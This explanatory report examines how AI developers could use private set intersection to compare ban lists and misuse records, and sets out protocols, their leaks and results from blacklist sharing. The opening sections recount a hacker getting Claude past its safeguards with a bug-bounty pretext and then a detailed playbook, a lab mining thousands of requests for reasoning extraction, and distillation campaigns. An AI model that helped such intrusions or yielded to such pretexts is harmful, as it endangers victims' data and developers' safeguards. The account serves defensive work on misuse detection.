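# Private set intersection for comparing misuse records between AI developers, and how the task differs from sharing cybersecurity blacklists

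## What records of misuse do AI developers keep, and what do they share today?

Private set intersection (PSI) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let two or more organisations learn which entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. AI developers keep lists they might compare this way, such as accounts they have banned, servers that attackers worked from, and prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Someone banned by one developer can move to another, and PSI might let the two companies notice this without handing over customer data. There is no known public report of AI developers using PSI with one another. Whether they could depends first on what their records contain and how much of that they already share.

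In December 2025 a hacker began using Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, to break into Mexican government networks. Over about a month the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to research by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security that Claims Journal (2026) reported. When Claude got stuck, the hacker asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how to move through the networks and which credentials to use. Gambit's researchers said that ChatGPT helped, but OpenAI said that its tools had refused. Both companies banned the accounts involved, and neither mentioned hearing from the other in its reported statement. Gambit connected the two sets of accounts after finding long Claude conversations in public view. If those conversations had not been public, each company might have banned the accounts on its own service without learning that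 the hacker had also used the other's.

Suppose developer A has banned Ana, Boris and Chen, and developer B has banned Chen, Dana and Emil. If they swap lists, A learns that Dana and Emil were customers of B, and B learns the same about Ana and Boris. If they run PSI instead, they learn that Chen is on both lists and, ideally, nothing more (real protocols leak a little). *Starlit* (2024), a design for detecting financial fraud, includes a formal definition. For two parties with sets S₁ and S₂ it comes to

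(S₁, S₂) → (S₁ ∩ S₂, ⊥)

where ⊥ stands for "nothing". One party gets the intersection and the other gets no output at all. Between rivals that is a real choice to settle beforehand, since A could find out about Chen while B stays in the dark.

Chen's entry is a misuse signal, meaning any record that a developer keeps as evidence of abuse. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, is also a misuse signal. In the Mexican case, the hacker first claimed to be hunting bugs for a reward, and Claude resisted when the instructions included deleting logs. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Cybersecurity teams have long kept a simpler record called a blacklist, which contains addresses, domains or other values that a defender blocks or watches because of their ties to attacks. Each entry,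 such as an IP address, is an indicator. AI developers hold indicators too, but much of what they know about abusers does not take the form of a blacklist.

### What a developer has on file

The records fall roughly into account identifiers, network and payment infrastructure, and the content of prompts or techniques.

Account identifiers are the most personal. An email address, phone number or payment card points to an account or its owner, though the owner may not be the abuser. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a bird-flu researcher who reached Claude from a region the company does not serve, using a privacy-email provider and an auto-generated username that reveal little about who they are. It also describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software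 uses to call a model, so the name on file was the victim's. In another case, Anthropic was able to trace a set of accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek by examining request metadata, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post from February.

A developer has reasons not to send such a list to a competitor. Everyone on it was a customer or was using a customer's credentials, and some will have been banned by mistake. The competitor could also learn commercial information from the list, namely how many accounts the developer bans and perhaps in which markets.

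Network and payment infrastructure includes the IP addresses, domains and proxy services used for abuse, and the cards that pay for accounts in bulk. A payment card can also serve as an account identifier, because a card used on one account identifies its holder, while the same card on many accounts suggests an organisation. Shared payment methods were among the patterns Anthropic observed in the DeepSeek traffic. Infrastructure records are the closest to a cybersecurity blacklist, and Anthropic publishes some of them. Its September report covers a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude-powered personas posed as people. Anthropic published the operator's domains, the address of a proxy and the names of the mobile application packages. It limited the public list to infrastructure that it judged the operator to control, and gave details such as the identities of the app-store publishers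 directly to Apple and Google.

One reason for this caution is that many operators hide behind residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary household connections, so an address in the logs may belong to a family that has never used Claude. Commercial proxy services also mix traffic from different customers. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and blended the traffic Anthropic was looking for with unrelated requests. An indicator drawn from that network would carry personal data about bystanders. It might also reveal to a competitor, or to anyone who obtained the competitor's files, which clues the developer's detection systems rely on.

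Content is the hardest to share in raw form. Anthropic recorded an experiment in which a lab barred from using Claude sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. The lab then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. A log of those requests reveals Claude's weak points. Logs may also contain other people's data. The Chinese company Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude to produce training material, and the names, contact details and corporate data of hundreds of people in those sessions became part of Anthropic's evidence of abuse.

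Some content is also incriminating only in bulk. In its February post, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently. Any student might write that prompt, but it became a signal of misuse when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. So a developer that wants to warn a rival often has no single incriminating string to send, only a description of a pattern, which is hard to use in a protocol that compares entries.

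### What developers already tell each other

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body launched in 2023 whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before it had a formal arrangement, the FMF helped researchers at one member notify their counterparts at others, for example when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement. The FMF set out its scope in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, restricting the sharing to members and to three categories of information:

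- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data);
- threats, such as potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities of the models themselves that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in developing biological weapons.

Jailbreaks and network indicators plainly fit. An account identifier could be shared only as information about a "potential threat actor", a category defined narrowly to cover threats aimed at gaining unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulating them. The agreement as a whole addresses risks to national security and public safety. The Mexican intruder would probably qualify, but a small-time fraudster banned for writing phishing emails and many others on a developer's ban list probably would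 not.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. In Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, the FMF listed nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection systems; threat intelligence, including indicators and "threat actor profiling" |
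| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse |
| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Safeguards | Defences against known attack methods |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model) |
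| Safe development of models | Training that closes known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
| Safety research | Research on responsible development and on independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies and compliance procedures |

The list of uses does not separately include closing an account because another member has closed one for the same person. A company could perhaps fit this under monitoring or profiling. But most of the list concerns learning how attackers work and building better defences, and little of it suggests checking customers against a shared register.

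The fullest public account of what developers have shared is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from 16 February 2026. The FMF wrote that members had shared information in the covered categories, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", so the six companies do exchange collections of jailbreaks. The FMF did not disclose how large the collections are, how often members add to them, or whether they share the prompts word for word. It announced a plan to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. In May it described the first year's results as promising and credited the sharing with concrete safety and security improvements, but again gave no figures.

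Developers have gone furthest in sharing information about actors who copy models without authorisation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies often do it legitimately. The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for distillation that often involves covert or indirect access and a breach of the developer's terms. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. These campaigns use thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the companies have a common adversary and a strong shared interest in detecting them.

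In its February post, Anthropic attributed three copying campaigns to particular Chinese labs, in some cases with help from industry partners "who observed the same actors and behaviors on their platforms". It also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. For two companies to conclude that they face the same actor, someone must have compared information such as an address, a payment habit or a prompt style. Anthropic did not say what information was compared, or whether any of it identified an account holder.

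Except where copying is concerned, Anthropic has described sharing information case by case. The dating-app operator used Claude for conversation, another company's model for suggested replies and an image model for profile pictures, and Anthropic passed the relevant details to those other providers. After investigating a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models, it shared its findings with "affected AI labs" and government authorities. In the dating-app case, Anthropic's own evidence showed that other providers' models were involved, so its investigators knew whom to contact. PSI would be most useful when neither company has reason to suspect that the other has dealt with the same person.

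Many malicious actors may well use more than one developer's models. In the October 2025 edition of its threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several AI models. In the February 2026 edition, it wrote that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and not always limited to one AI model. These observations come from cases that investigators chose to pursue, so they don't show what share of one developer's banned users would appear on another's list. If that share is tiny, an elaborate protocol for finding those users may not be worth running.

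None of the FMF's public statements describes members exchanging records of individual users, either as whole ban lists or one at a time. In accounts of its own cases, Anthropic refers to "findings", "details" and "technical indicators", which may or may not include email addresses. The safest reading is that the six members share jailbreak collections and some information about serious actors, and that there is no public evidence that they routinely compare banned customers.

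The FMF says companies hold back because sharing depends on trust, and its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable, so there is evidently some legal doubt about even this exchange, the best established. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also urged that channels for frontier risks should favour signal over volume. PSI can help with this, because a company that enters a hundred thousand records gets back only the matches. It does much less to resolve the legal doubts, since a match still reveals something about one company's customer to a competitor.

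### Proposals for wider sharing

Other groups want broader channels. Muncaster (2026) reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance had announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI security under the Department of Homeland Security, like those that banks and power companies already have. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of policy recommendations from June, that centre would serve the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop frontier models. *AI Integrity* recommends including those developers, along with data centre operators and national security agencies, so that each company can see attack patterns that others have observed. The proposed institutions could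 share information through ordinary reports and spreadsheets as easily as through cryptography.

No AI developer or industry body is publicly known to have proposed or deployed PSI for comparing misuse records. The nearest published work is *BinaryShield* (2025), a design for services built on language models that need to warn each other about malicious prompts when privacy rules prevent them from sharing user text. Each service converts a suspicious prompt into a fingerprint, a short code that is similar for prompts with similar meaning. Before sharing the fingerprint, the service flips each bit with some probability, so that recipients can't be sure what any one bit originally was. The other services compare the noisy fingerprint with their own. Privacy depends on this noise because every participant receives the fingerprint, including those with no matching entry. With PSI, those participants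 should learn nothing about the prompt.

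## How does private set intersection work, and what does it still reveal?

If two developers compare ban lists by swapping hashed entries, each can still uncover entries that only the other holds. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short string, always the same one for the same input, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string. The developers can each hash their list, swap the results, and find shared entries by looking for strings that appear on both lists. But developer B can also hash every possible entry and check which results appear on developer A's list, which reveals A's entries without reversing the function.

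An IPv4 address, the older but still widely used kind of internet address, is a 32-bit number, so only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, exist. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2014), in *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation*, put the number of routable ones at 3.7 billion. A modern graphics card computes billions of hashes a second, so B can hash every address within seconds and compare the results with A's list. Phone numbers are no safer, because a US number has ten digits, which allows at most ten billion, and anyone who knows the area code has only ten million left to try. A payment card number usually has sixteen digits, but the first six or eight identify the issuer and the last is a checksum, which leaves at most a billion possibilities per issuer code.

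Email addresses have no fixed range, but they are guessable because people build them from names and a few popular providers, and leaked databases contain huge numbers of real ones. B can also hash its own customers' addresses to find out which of those customers A has banned, even if the two companies agreed to compare only ban lists.

Salting the hashes, as websites do with stored passwords, doesn't help here. A salt is a random value mixed into each entry before hashing, and the lists match only if both companies use the same one, so B would know it. B can also keep A's hashed list and test next year's customers against it. Swapping hashes is safe only for entries that nobody could guess, such as a stolen API key that is a long random string.

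### The Diffie-Hellman protocol

The oldest PSI protocols add a secret from each company to the scrambling, so neither can scramble an entry alone. Catherine Meadows published one in 1986, and Bernardo Huberman, Matt Franklin and Tad Hogg published another in 1999, before the name PSI existed. Both build on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Each company picks a secret exponent, raises the hash of each entry to that power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.

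The prime 23 is far too small for real use but makes the steps easy to follow. Suppose A's two entries hash to 2 and 3, and B's hash to 3 and 13, so they share the entry that hashes to 3. A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5.

1. A raises its hashes to the power 3. It gets 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27, which leaves remainder 4, and sends {8, 4} to B.
2. B raises these to the power 5 and returns the remainders {16, 12} in the same order.
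3. B raises its own hashes to the power 5. It gets 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and 13⁵, which leaves 4. It sends {13, 4}, in random order if the list is longer than this.
4. A raises those to the power 3 and gets {12, 18}.

A now compares {16, 12} with {12, 18} and finds 12 in both. B returned 12 in second place, so A's second entry is the shared one.

The order of the exponents doesn't matter, because (hᵃ)ᵇ and (hᵇ)ᵃ both equal hᵃᵇ. The shared entry becomes 3¹⁵ either way, and the remainder is 12. A match is meaningful only after both exponents have been applied. For example, the number 4 appears in both first messages, but A computed it from 3 and B from 13.

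The secret exponent also prevents the guessing attack. B can still hash every candidate, but without A's exponent it can't check which one produced the 8 it sees. The 8 is 2³ here, but 3¹⁰ and 13² also leave remainder 8. With a prime as small as 23, B could try all the exponents and narrow down the candidates. Practical versions use elliptic curves, a different kind of arithmetic in which the same technique works, with around 10⁷⁵ possible exponents. No known method on an ordinary computer can find the right exponent, or even test whether a guessed entry fits. A also picks a new exponent for each run, so B can't test new customers against old messages.

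Raising every entry to a large power takes time. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the running time of modern versions of this protocol at tens of seconds for lists of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries.

### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

With a small change, the same arithmetic gives an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a protocol in which A gets its entry scrambled with B's key, without B seeing the entry or A seeing the key. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a common version in which A blinds its entry, B applies the key, and A removes the blinding.

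In the toy case, A takes the hash 3 and blinds it with the exponent 3, which gives 4. B applies its key, 5, and returns 12. A then raises 12 to the power 4, which undoes the cubing for these numbers, and gets 13. That is the remainder of 3⁵, exactly what B computes when it applies its key to the same entry on its own list. (The real protocol hashes the result once more.)

Han, Kim and colleagues describe how to build PSI from an OPRF in *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*. A obtains the keyed value of each of its entries through the OPRF. B computes the keyed values of its own entries and sends them in random order, and A looks for matches. In the toy case, A holds {9, 13} and B sends the keyed values of 13 and 4. The keyed value of 4 looks like a random number to A, which can't test further guesses without going back to B. B can therefore count A's guesses and stop answering, which it couldn't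 do if they had simply swapped lists of hashes. This form of PSI also suits lookup services, where one company answers another's queries as they arise.

### How newer protocols handle a million entries in about a second

The fastest protocols do a small, fixed amount of slow arithmetic at the start, then use quick operations for each entry. Most rely on one of two tools.

In oblivious transfer, A offers two messages and B receives the one it chooses. A doesn't learn which one B chose, and B learns nothing about the other. Ling and colleagues start with 128 of these transfers. In each, A holds two random strings and B picks one at random. For every entry on its list, A computes a bit from each string and records which pairs of bits differ. A stores these records in an oblivious key-value store, a data structure that returns the right record for each of A's entries and noise for any other entry,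 without revealing which entries went in.

B then computes bits for each of its own entries from the strings it holds. Where it holds the second string of a pair, it uses the note to correct the bit to what the first string would have given. If the entry is on A's list, B gets the same 128 bits that A gets from its first strings. If it isn't, the notes are effectively random and the bits don't match. B hashes its results and sends them to A, which checks which hashes match its own.

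The other tool is vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which gives the two companies random numbers that fit together. For a single entry, say that B gets Δ = 7 and v = 2, while A gets u = 5 and w = 37. These satisfy

w = Δ·u + v

and neither side knows the other's pair. A's entry hashes to 10. A adds u and sends 15, which tells B nothing because u is random. B computes 7 × 15 + 2 = 107. To test an entry of its own that hashes to 10, B subtracts 7 × 10 and gets 37, which is A's number w. If B's entry hashes to 11, B subtracts 77 and gets 30, which A can't connect to any entry without knowing Δ. As before, B hashes its results before sending them. In the full protocol A packs its whole list into a key-value store and hides it with a long vector of random numbers, so one message covers every entry.

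Rindal and Schoppmann, in *VOLE-PSI*, needed 6.2 seconds and less than 59 megabytes for a million entries. Raghuraman and Rindal (2022), in *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE*, cut the time to 0.37 seconds, or 0.16 with four processor threads. Ling and colleagues then ran several protocols on one laptop and throttled the connection to imitate slower networks. For lists of about a million entries on each side they measured these times, in seconds:

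| Protocol | Fast local network | 100 Mbps | 10 Mbps | Data sent (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer, 2016 design | 2.6 | 11.5 | 91.1 | 114 |
| VOLE | 1.03 | 3.7 | 26 | 32 |
| Ling and colleagues | 0.74 | 3.3 | 25.8 | 30 |
| Ling and colleagues, secure against cheating | 0.76 | 3.8 | 29.1 | 36 |
| Ling and colleagues, count only | 3.4 | 20.1 | 173.4 | 209 |
| Ling and colleagues, sum only | 3.5 | 22.2 | 189.6 | 233 |

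PSI is also fast when the lists differ in length. The version that is secure against cheating compared about 16,000 entries with about 4 million in 0.36 seconds on the fast network. A small laboratory could therefore quickly check its bans against those of a much larger one, so computing power isn't what keeps AI developers from using PSI.

### Returning only a count or a sum

Sometimes companies don't want to reveal even the matches. NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, a reference page from the US standards agency, describes variants that apply a function to the matches and return only its output. The simplest returns the number of shared entries. Two AI developers could use it to learn how many banned users they have in common, and decide whether a fuller comparison is worthwhile, before either identifies anyone.

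The Diffie-Hellman protocol needs one extra step to count matches without identifying them. B shuffles A's numbers before returning them, so A still sees that one number appears in both sets but no longer knows which of its entries it belongs to. Ling and colleagues use a more general method called circuit PSI. For each comparison, the companies each hold a random-looking piece of a yes-or-no answer, and neither piece reveals the answer on its own. A second protocol adds up the answers without revealing any single one. The extra work is why the count takes 3.4 seconds rather than 0.74.

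The protocol can compute a sum in much the same way. One company attaches a number to each of its entries, and the protocol returns the total for the entries both companies share. Advertisers use this to learn how much people spent after seeing an advert. A developer might attach the number of abusive requests each banned account sent, and learn how many of those requests came from users the other developer has also banned.

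With more than two parties, threshold PSI reveals only the entries that at least a chosen number of them hold. All these protocols match only identical entries. Changing one letter produces an unrelated hash, so matching reworded jailbreaks requires fuzzy matching, which needs other methods.

### What "secure" means

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of dishonest participant. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may send anything.

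Arpaci and colleagues use the standard test for the semi-honest case. A protocol passes if an efficient algorithm, called a simulator, can use only A's own list and A's result to produce messages that nobody can tell apart from the ones A really received. A could have made up such messages by itself, so it can't have learned anything from the real ones beyond the result.

Protection against malicious parties used to add substantial overhead. Rindal and Schoppmann found that their VOLE protocol could provide it with effectively no extra overhead, and in tests by Ling and colleagues this protection added 0.02 seconds on the fast network. The protocols in the table that compute counts and sums are secure only against semi-honest parties. Ling and colleagues describe the one known malicious-secure design for circuit PSI as impractical because it takes nearly 20 times as long to run as an earlier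 semi-honest design.

The proofs can also be wrong. Han and colleagues found a flaw in the security proof behind several leading protocols. The receiving company declares how many entries it will test, but a cheat could build a key-value store that worked for more entries than the proof allowed. Ruling this out with the older, more cautious calculation would increase communication by 1,371 per cent for a list of a million entries. Han and colleagues suggested repairs that need less communication, and Ling and colleagues adopted one in which the other company supplies a fresh random value, so that a cheat can't prepare such a store in advance. Developers setting up PSI today would want a version with this repair.

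*PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious security ensures only that a party's messages are consistent with some list. That list can still be false, or differ from the one the party used last week.

### What the result gives away

Even when everyone is honest, a match tells A that B had Chen as a customer and banned him. PSI is meant to reveal this, so a better protocol wouldn't hide it. The companies could compute only the number of matches, but then A would have no name to act on. They could also add noise to the result. *Differentially Private Two-Party Set Operations* defines a version of PSI that does this, for cases where the intersection is itself sensitive. Under differential privacy, any given result must be almost as likely whether or not any one entry is on the list. The result must therefore sometimes be wrong. It might leave out Chen, or report that B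 also banned Ana when only A did. Such errors may be tolerable in a statistical study, but they make the result a poor basis for closing someone's account.

PSI also reveals how long the lists are. The usual definitions, including those that Freudiger and colleagues and Ling and colleagues use, don't require the protocol to hide length. A developer that wants to hide how many accounts it has banned can pad its list with random dummies up to an agreed round number. Padding takes few computing resources. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, going from about 65,000 entries to about a million raised the time from 0.02 to 0.74 seconds and the data sent from 2 to 30 megabytes. But padding also makes it easier to hide guesses, because B can't tell them from dummies. A company that has banned 65,000 people but is allowed to submit a million entries could include more than 900,000 guesses.

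Lists change, so developers would want to repeat the comparison, and the differences between runs also reveal information. If A's list stays the same and Chen shows up as a new match on Tuesday, B added him since the last run. If he disappears from the matches the following week, B has probably reinstated him. A could use these changes to work out how quickly B catches people and how often it reverses bans. *Updatable Private Set Intersection and Beyond* (Alborch, Chauvier and colleagues) reduces the work of repeated comparisons by running PSI on a few smaller sets rather than on the whole updated list, but a daily result still shows what changed that day. Less frequent runs make the timing less precise but delay warnings. With a monthly comparison, Chen could use B's model for up to a month after A bans him.

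Some protocols leak more than their official result because their designers gave up some privacy for speed. This matters for matching accounts, which usually have several identifiers. A developer would like to treat two records as the same person if they share an email address, phone number or card. Meta designed a protocol for this kind of matching, but *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon et al., 2026) showed that it also exposes a disguised map of which records share values. A party that chose its entries carefully could use the map to reconstruct parts of the other party's records after a single run. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak and said that no production system uses the protocol. Running PSI separately for each kind of identifier is safer, but it gives the parties more results to learn from.

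### Entries that a company makes up

Input substitution means entering values one doesn't really hold to find out whether the other party has them. Say B wants to catch Chen before he does any harm, so it enters all its current customers rather than its ban list. A enters the accounts it has banned, and both companies see the matches. But A quietly adds the email addresses of 5,000 engineers at firms it would like to win as clients, falsely labeling them as abusers. Any of them who match are customers of B, so A's sales team learns whom to contact. B sees some of its best customers flagged for misuse and may suspend them.

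A follows every step of the protocol correctly during this attack. B sees only a list 5,000 entries longer than it would otherwise have been, and some puzzling matches. Arpaci and colleagues note that even PSI with malicious security is vulnerable to this attack.

The damage depends on what each developer enters and who gets the result. If B enters only its ban list, A learns which of its 5,000 guesses B has banned, which is much less useful to a sales team. If B enters all its customers but keeps the result to itself, A gets no direct answer, though it may be able to infer one from what B does next. Goel and colleagues describe a similar attack on services that check whether a user's password has leaked. An attacker who controls the service adds passwords that haven't leaked, then watches whether the user changes theirs. Similarly, A could enter a well-known customer of B and watch whether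 that customer loses access.

Fast protocols make such guessing easier. Ling and colleagues compared lists of 2²⁴ entries, almost 17 million, in 14.4 seconds, so a single run could test every phone number in a US area code. At the same rate, 256 runs would cover every IPv4 address in about an hour. Unless B limits how many entries it will accept, the protocol therefore allows the same guessing attack that ruled out plain hashing.

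This kind of trust became an issue in 2021, when Apple proposed a form of PSI to compare users' iCloud photos with known images of child sexual abuse. Critics worried that Apple could add other pictures to the set or use different sets for different users. Better encryption wouldn't have addressed these concerns, because they were about which images Apple would put in the set. Goel and colleagues recount that the controversy eventually led to the project's shutdown.

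Freudiger and colleagues, writing about companies that share attack data, considered it realistic to assume honest inputs. They argued that firms in a long-term relationship will eventually catch a partner that misbehaves. This argument is partly convincing for AI developers, because there are only a few large ones and each would have a lot to lose if exposed. But PSI makes cheating hard to detect, because B never sees A's non-matching entries and a match that looks wrong could be an honest mistake.

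Authorised PSI addresses the problem by requiring certified inputs. A trusted judge checks and signs each entry, and the protocol ignores unsigned ones. For ban lists, the judge would have to see evidence of abuse for every account. Goel and colleagues object that showing the list to a third party defeats the purpose of PSI, and a judge that has seen both lists could compare them itself. They also measured 31.6 seconds of computation for a million entries in a recent authorised protocol, in which the judge and the company whose list it certifies must exchange another 112 megabytes beforehand.

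Their remedy is a commitment, a short code that commits a company to one list without revealing it. Each company publishes a 32-byte code and then proves in every run that it hasn't added entries. The receiving company must use exactly the committed list, but the sending company can still leave entries out, perhaps to protect a favoured customer. This took 1.22 to 1.98 times as long as ordinary VOLE-based PSI and sent 1.57 to 2.04 times as much data, depending on list size and network.

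A commitment stops A from tailoring its list to each partner, but A can still commit to a false list. Ban lists also grow every day, so A could add its guesses in a routine update. The commitment does leave a record that an auditor can check later. If the auditor asks A to justify a random sample of the committed entries, A has to produce evidence of abuse for each or admit that it has none. With 5,000 invented entries in a list of 100,000, a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of missing them all. The auditor sees personal data for those 100 accounts, whereas a judge certifying the list would have seen it for all 100,000.

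### Finding individuals from counts alone

Revealing one count of matches is usually much safer than revealing a list of names, but revealing several counts may not be. If A enters 1,000 names and gets a count of 40, then adds Dana's name and gets 41, A learns that Dana is on B's list.

Testing people one at a time would be slow and conspicuous, so Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used a method similar to binary search. Suppose A has eight suspects and the first count shows that exactly one is on B's list. A enters four of them and gets 0, which clears all four. It enters two of the remaining four and gets 1, then enters one of those two and gets 0, so the other must be the match. A has now checked all eight people in four runs, including the first. It can skip some runs because once it knows the count for a group and for half of that group, it can subtract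 to get the count for the other half.

Guo and colleagues improved on this by taking into account that some people are more likely than others to be on a list. Across three realistic scenarios, their two attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average. In a scenario based on COVID-19 contact tracing, the improved attack found 25.9 tokens of infected patients in 135 runs, about one and a half times as many as the basic attack. An AI developer would have plenty of background knowledge about who is likely to be on a list. For example, accounts created through a privacy-email provider may well appear on ban lists more often than accounts of large corporate clients.

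A natural response is to limit the number of runs. In *AnonPSI*, Jiang, Du and Yan, researchers at TikTok, designed attacks for use under such a limit. In one of their examples, three of eight people are on the list and the attacker has two runs. The first run gives the total, 3. If the attacker then enters four people, there is a one-in-seven chance that the result reveals whether each of four people is on the list, an average of 0.57 memberships revealed. If the attacker enters only two, there is a 13-in-28 chance that both are on the list or both are off it, which reveals two memberships, an average of 0.93. The attack calculates the best group size for each step in advance, given how many runs remain.

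Revealing a sum can leak more than revealing a count. In the version that Jiang and colleagues attacked, the company that supplies the numbers also receives the total, so it can search for combinations of entries that add up to it. It could also choose the numbers so that each total matches only one combination. If A attaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 to four names and the total is 5, A learns from a single run that the first and third names are on B's list. To avoid this, B could supply the numbers while A receives the total, or the companies could restrict the numbers to a narrow range. But Raguso and colleagues caution that checks on the permitted range don't rule out attacks that use valid inputs.

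They are also wary of run limits. A limit based on the best attack known today will be too generous when someone finds a better one, so it should be based on the most any attack could achieve. As a rough bound, a count between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits. If each of 1,000 people is equally likely to be on or off the list, no attack can therefore be sure of working out everyone's status in fewer than about 100 runs. Four runs a year is far below that, but could still expose a few people whom the attacker singled out. Raguso and colleagues add that attackers can get round a limit by posing as several participants. This is harder in a group of six companies that know one another than on a public service, but two members could still pool their results.

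The remaining remedy is to add noise to the count. *Split Count and Share* (2023) describes a differentially private protocol that estimates the overlap and exchanges the same amount of data however long the lists are. Noise would hide the step from 40 to 41 that exposed Dana. It doesn't stop an attacker who can run the protocol many times, because Jiang and colleagues also built a statistical attack that keeps a probability for each person, updates it after every run and accepts a guess once it is likely enough. Raguso and colleagues report that some of the *AnonPSI* attacks remained effective against a differentially private version of the count. Noise therefore works best with a strict limit on runs, and only where the overlap is large. An error of 20 hardly matters if two developers share 3,000 banned accounts, but it makes the estimate useless if they share a dozen.

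## What has private set intersection achieved for cybersecurity blacklists?

PSI has helped organisations predict more attacks from one another's logs, though the gain depends heavily on who takes part. All the results so far come from experiments on recorded logs, and none of the studies describes an organisation using PSI in daily operation. The Canadian programme that supplied logs for the newest test still collects them in readable form.

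### Predicting the next day's attackers

Predictive blacklisting uses past attacks on a network to predict which addresses will attack it next. Organisations can make better predictions by pooling their logs, but the logs may expose weak defences and customer information. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2015) tested whether organisations could get most of the benefit of pooling while sharing less data with each other.

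The study used two months of reports from DShield, a service to which organisations volunteer records of suspicious traffic. Removing contributors that reported very little left about 2 billion attacks on 188,522 organisations. The study sampled 100 organisations at random, giving 4,950 possible pairs, and repeated the sampling 100 times.

In this design, each pair first runs a count-only protocol to learn how many attacking addresses both have seen. The 50 pairs with the highest counts become partners. Partners then run a version of PSI that returns each shared address with the times and ports of its attacks on the other partner.

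It may seem odd that an organisation gains anything from data about addresses it already has. The reason lies in how the prediction works. Each address gets a score for tomorrow:

score(t + 1) = Σ α(1 − α)^(t − t′) · r(t′)

The term r(t′) indicates whether the address attacked on day t′, and Freudiger and colleagues set α to 0.9. An attack today adds 0.9 to tomorrow's score, while an attack three days ago adds only 0.0009. Suppose an address attacked company A on Monday and company B on Thursday. Using only its own log, A would give the address almost no chance of attacking on Friday. Adding B's record raises the score above 0.9, so A knows to watch for the address.

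Organisations with partners correctly predicted 105% more attacks on average than they did alone, with gains ranging from zero to 700%. Three other ways of choosing partners, which measure how similar two logs are relative to their size, brought gains of only 37% to 58%. They tended to pair organisations whose logs were short or nearly identical, so the partners gained little new information from each other. A count of shared attackers favours partners that have recorded many attacks.

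When partners shared only the attackers they had in common, they predicted attacks almost as well as when they shared whole logs. False alarms, meaning predicted attackers that didn't show up, rose by 4% when they shared only common attackers and by 55% when they shared everything. The entries that PSI hides were therefore mostly not useful for this task.

The 105% average covers only the organisations that had a partner, about 19 of the 100. Someone also had to see all 4,950 counts to pick the best 50 pairs, which organisations dealing with each other directly couldn't do.

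De Cristofaro, with Melis and Pyrgelis, later rebuilt the system and measured it again in *Building and Measuring Privacy-Preserving Predictive Blacklists* (2015) and *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2018). The two papers used 15 days of DShield reports, about 30 million attacks in all, with 70 regular contributors at a time. They compared direct pairing with an older central system that reads everyone's logs, and with a new design. In the new design, a coordinator sees only the counts of shared attackers and sorts organisations into groups, whose members then use PSI among themselves.

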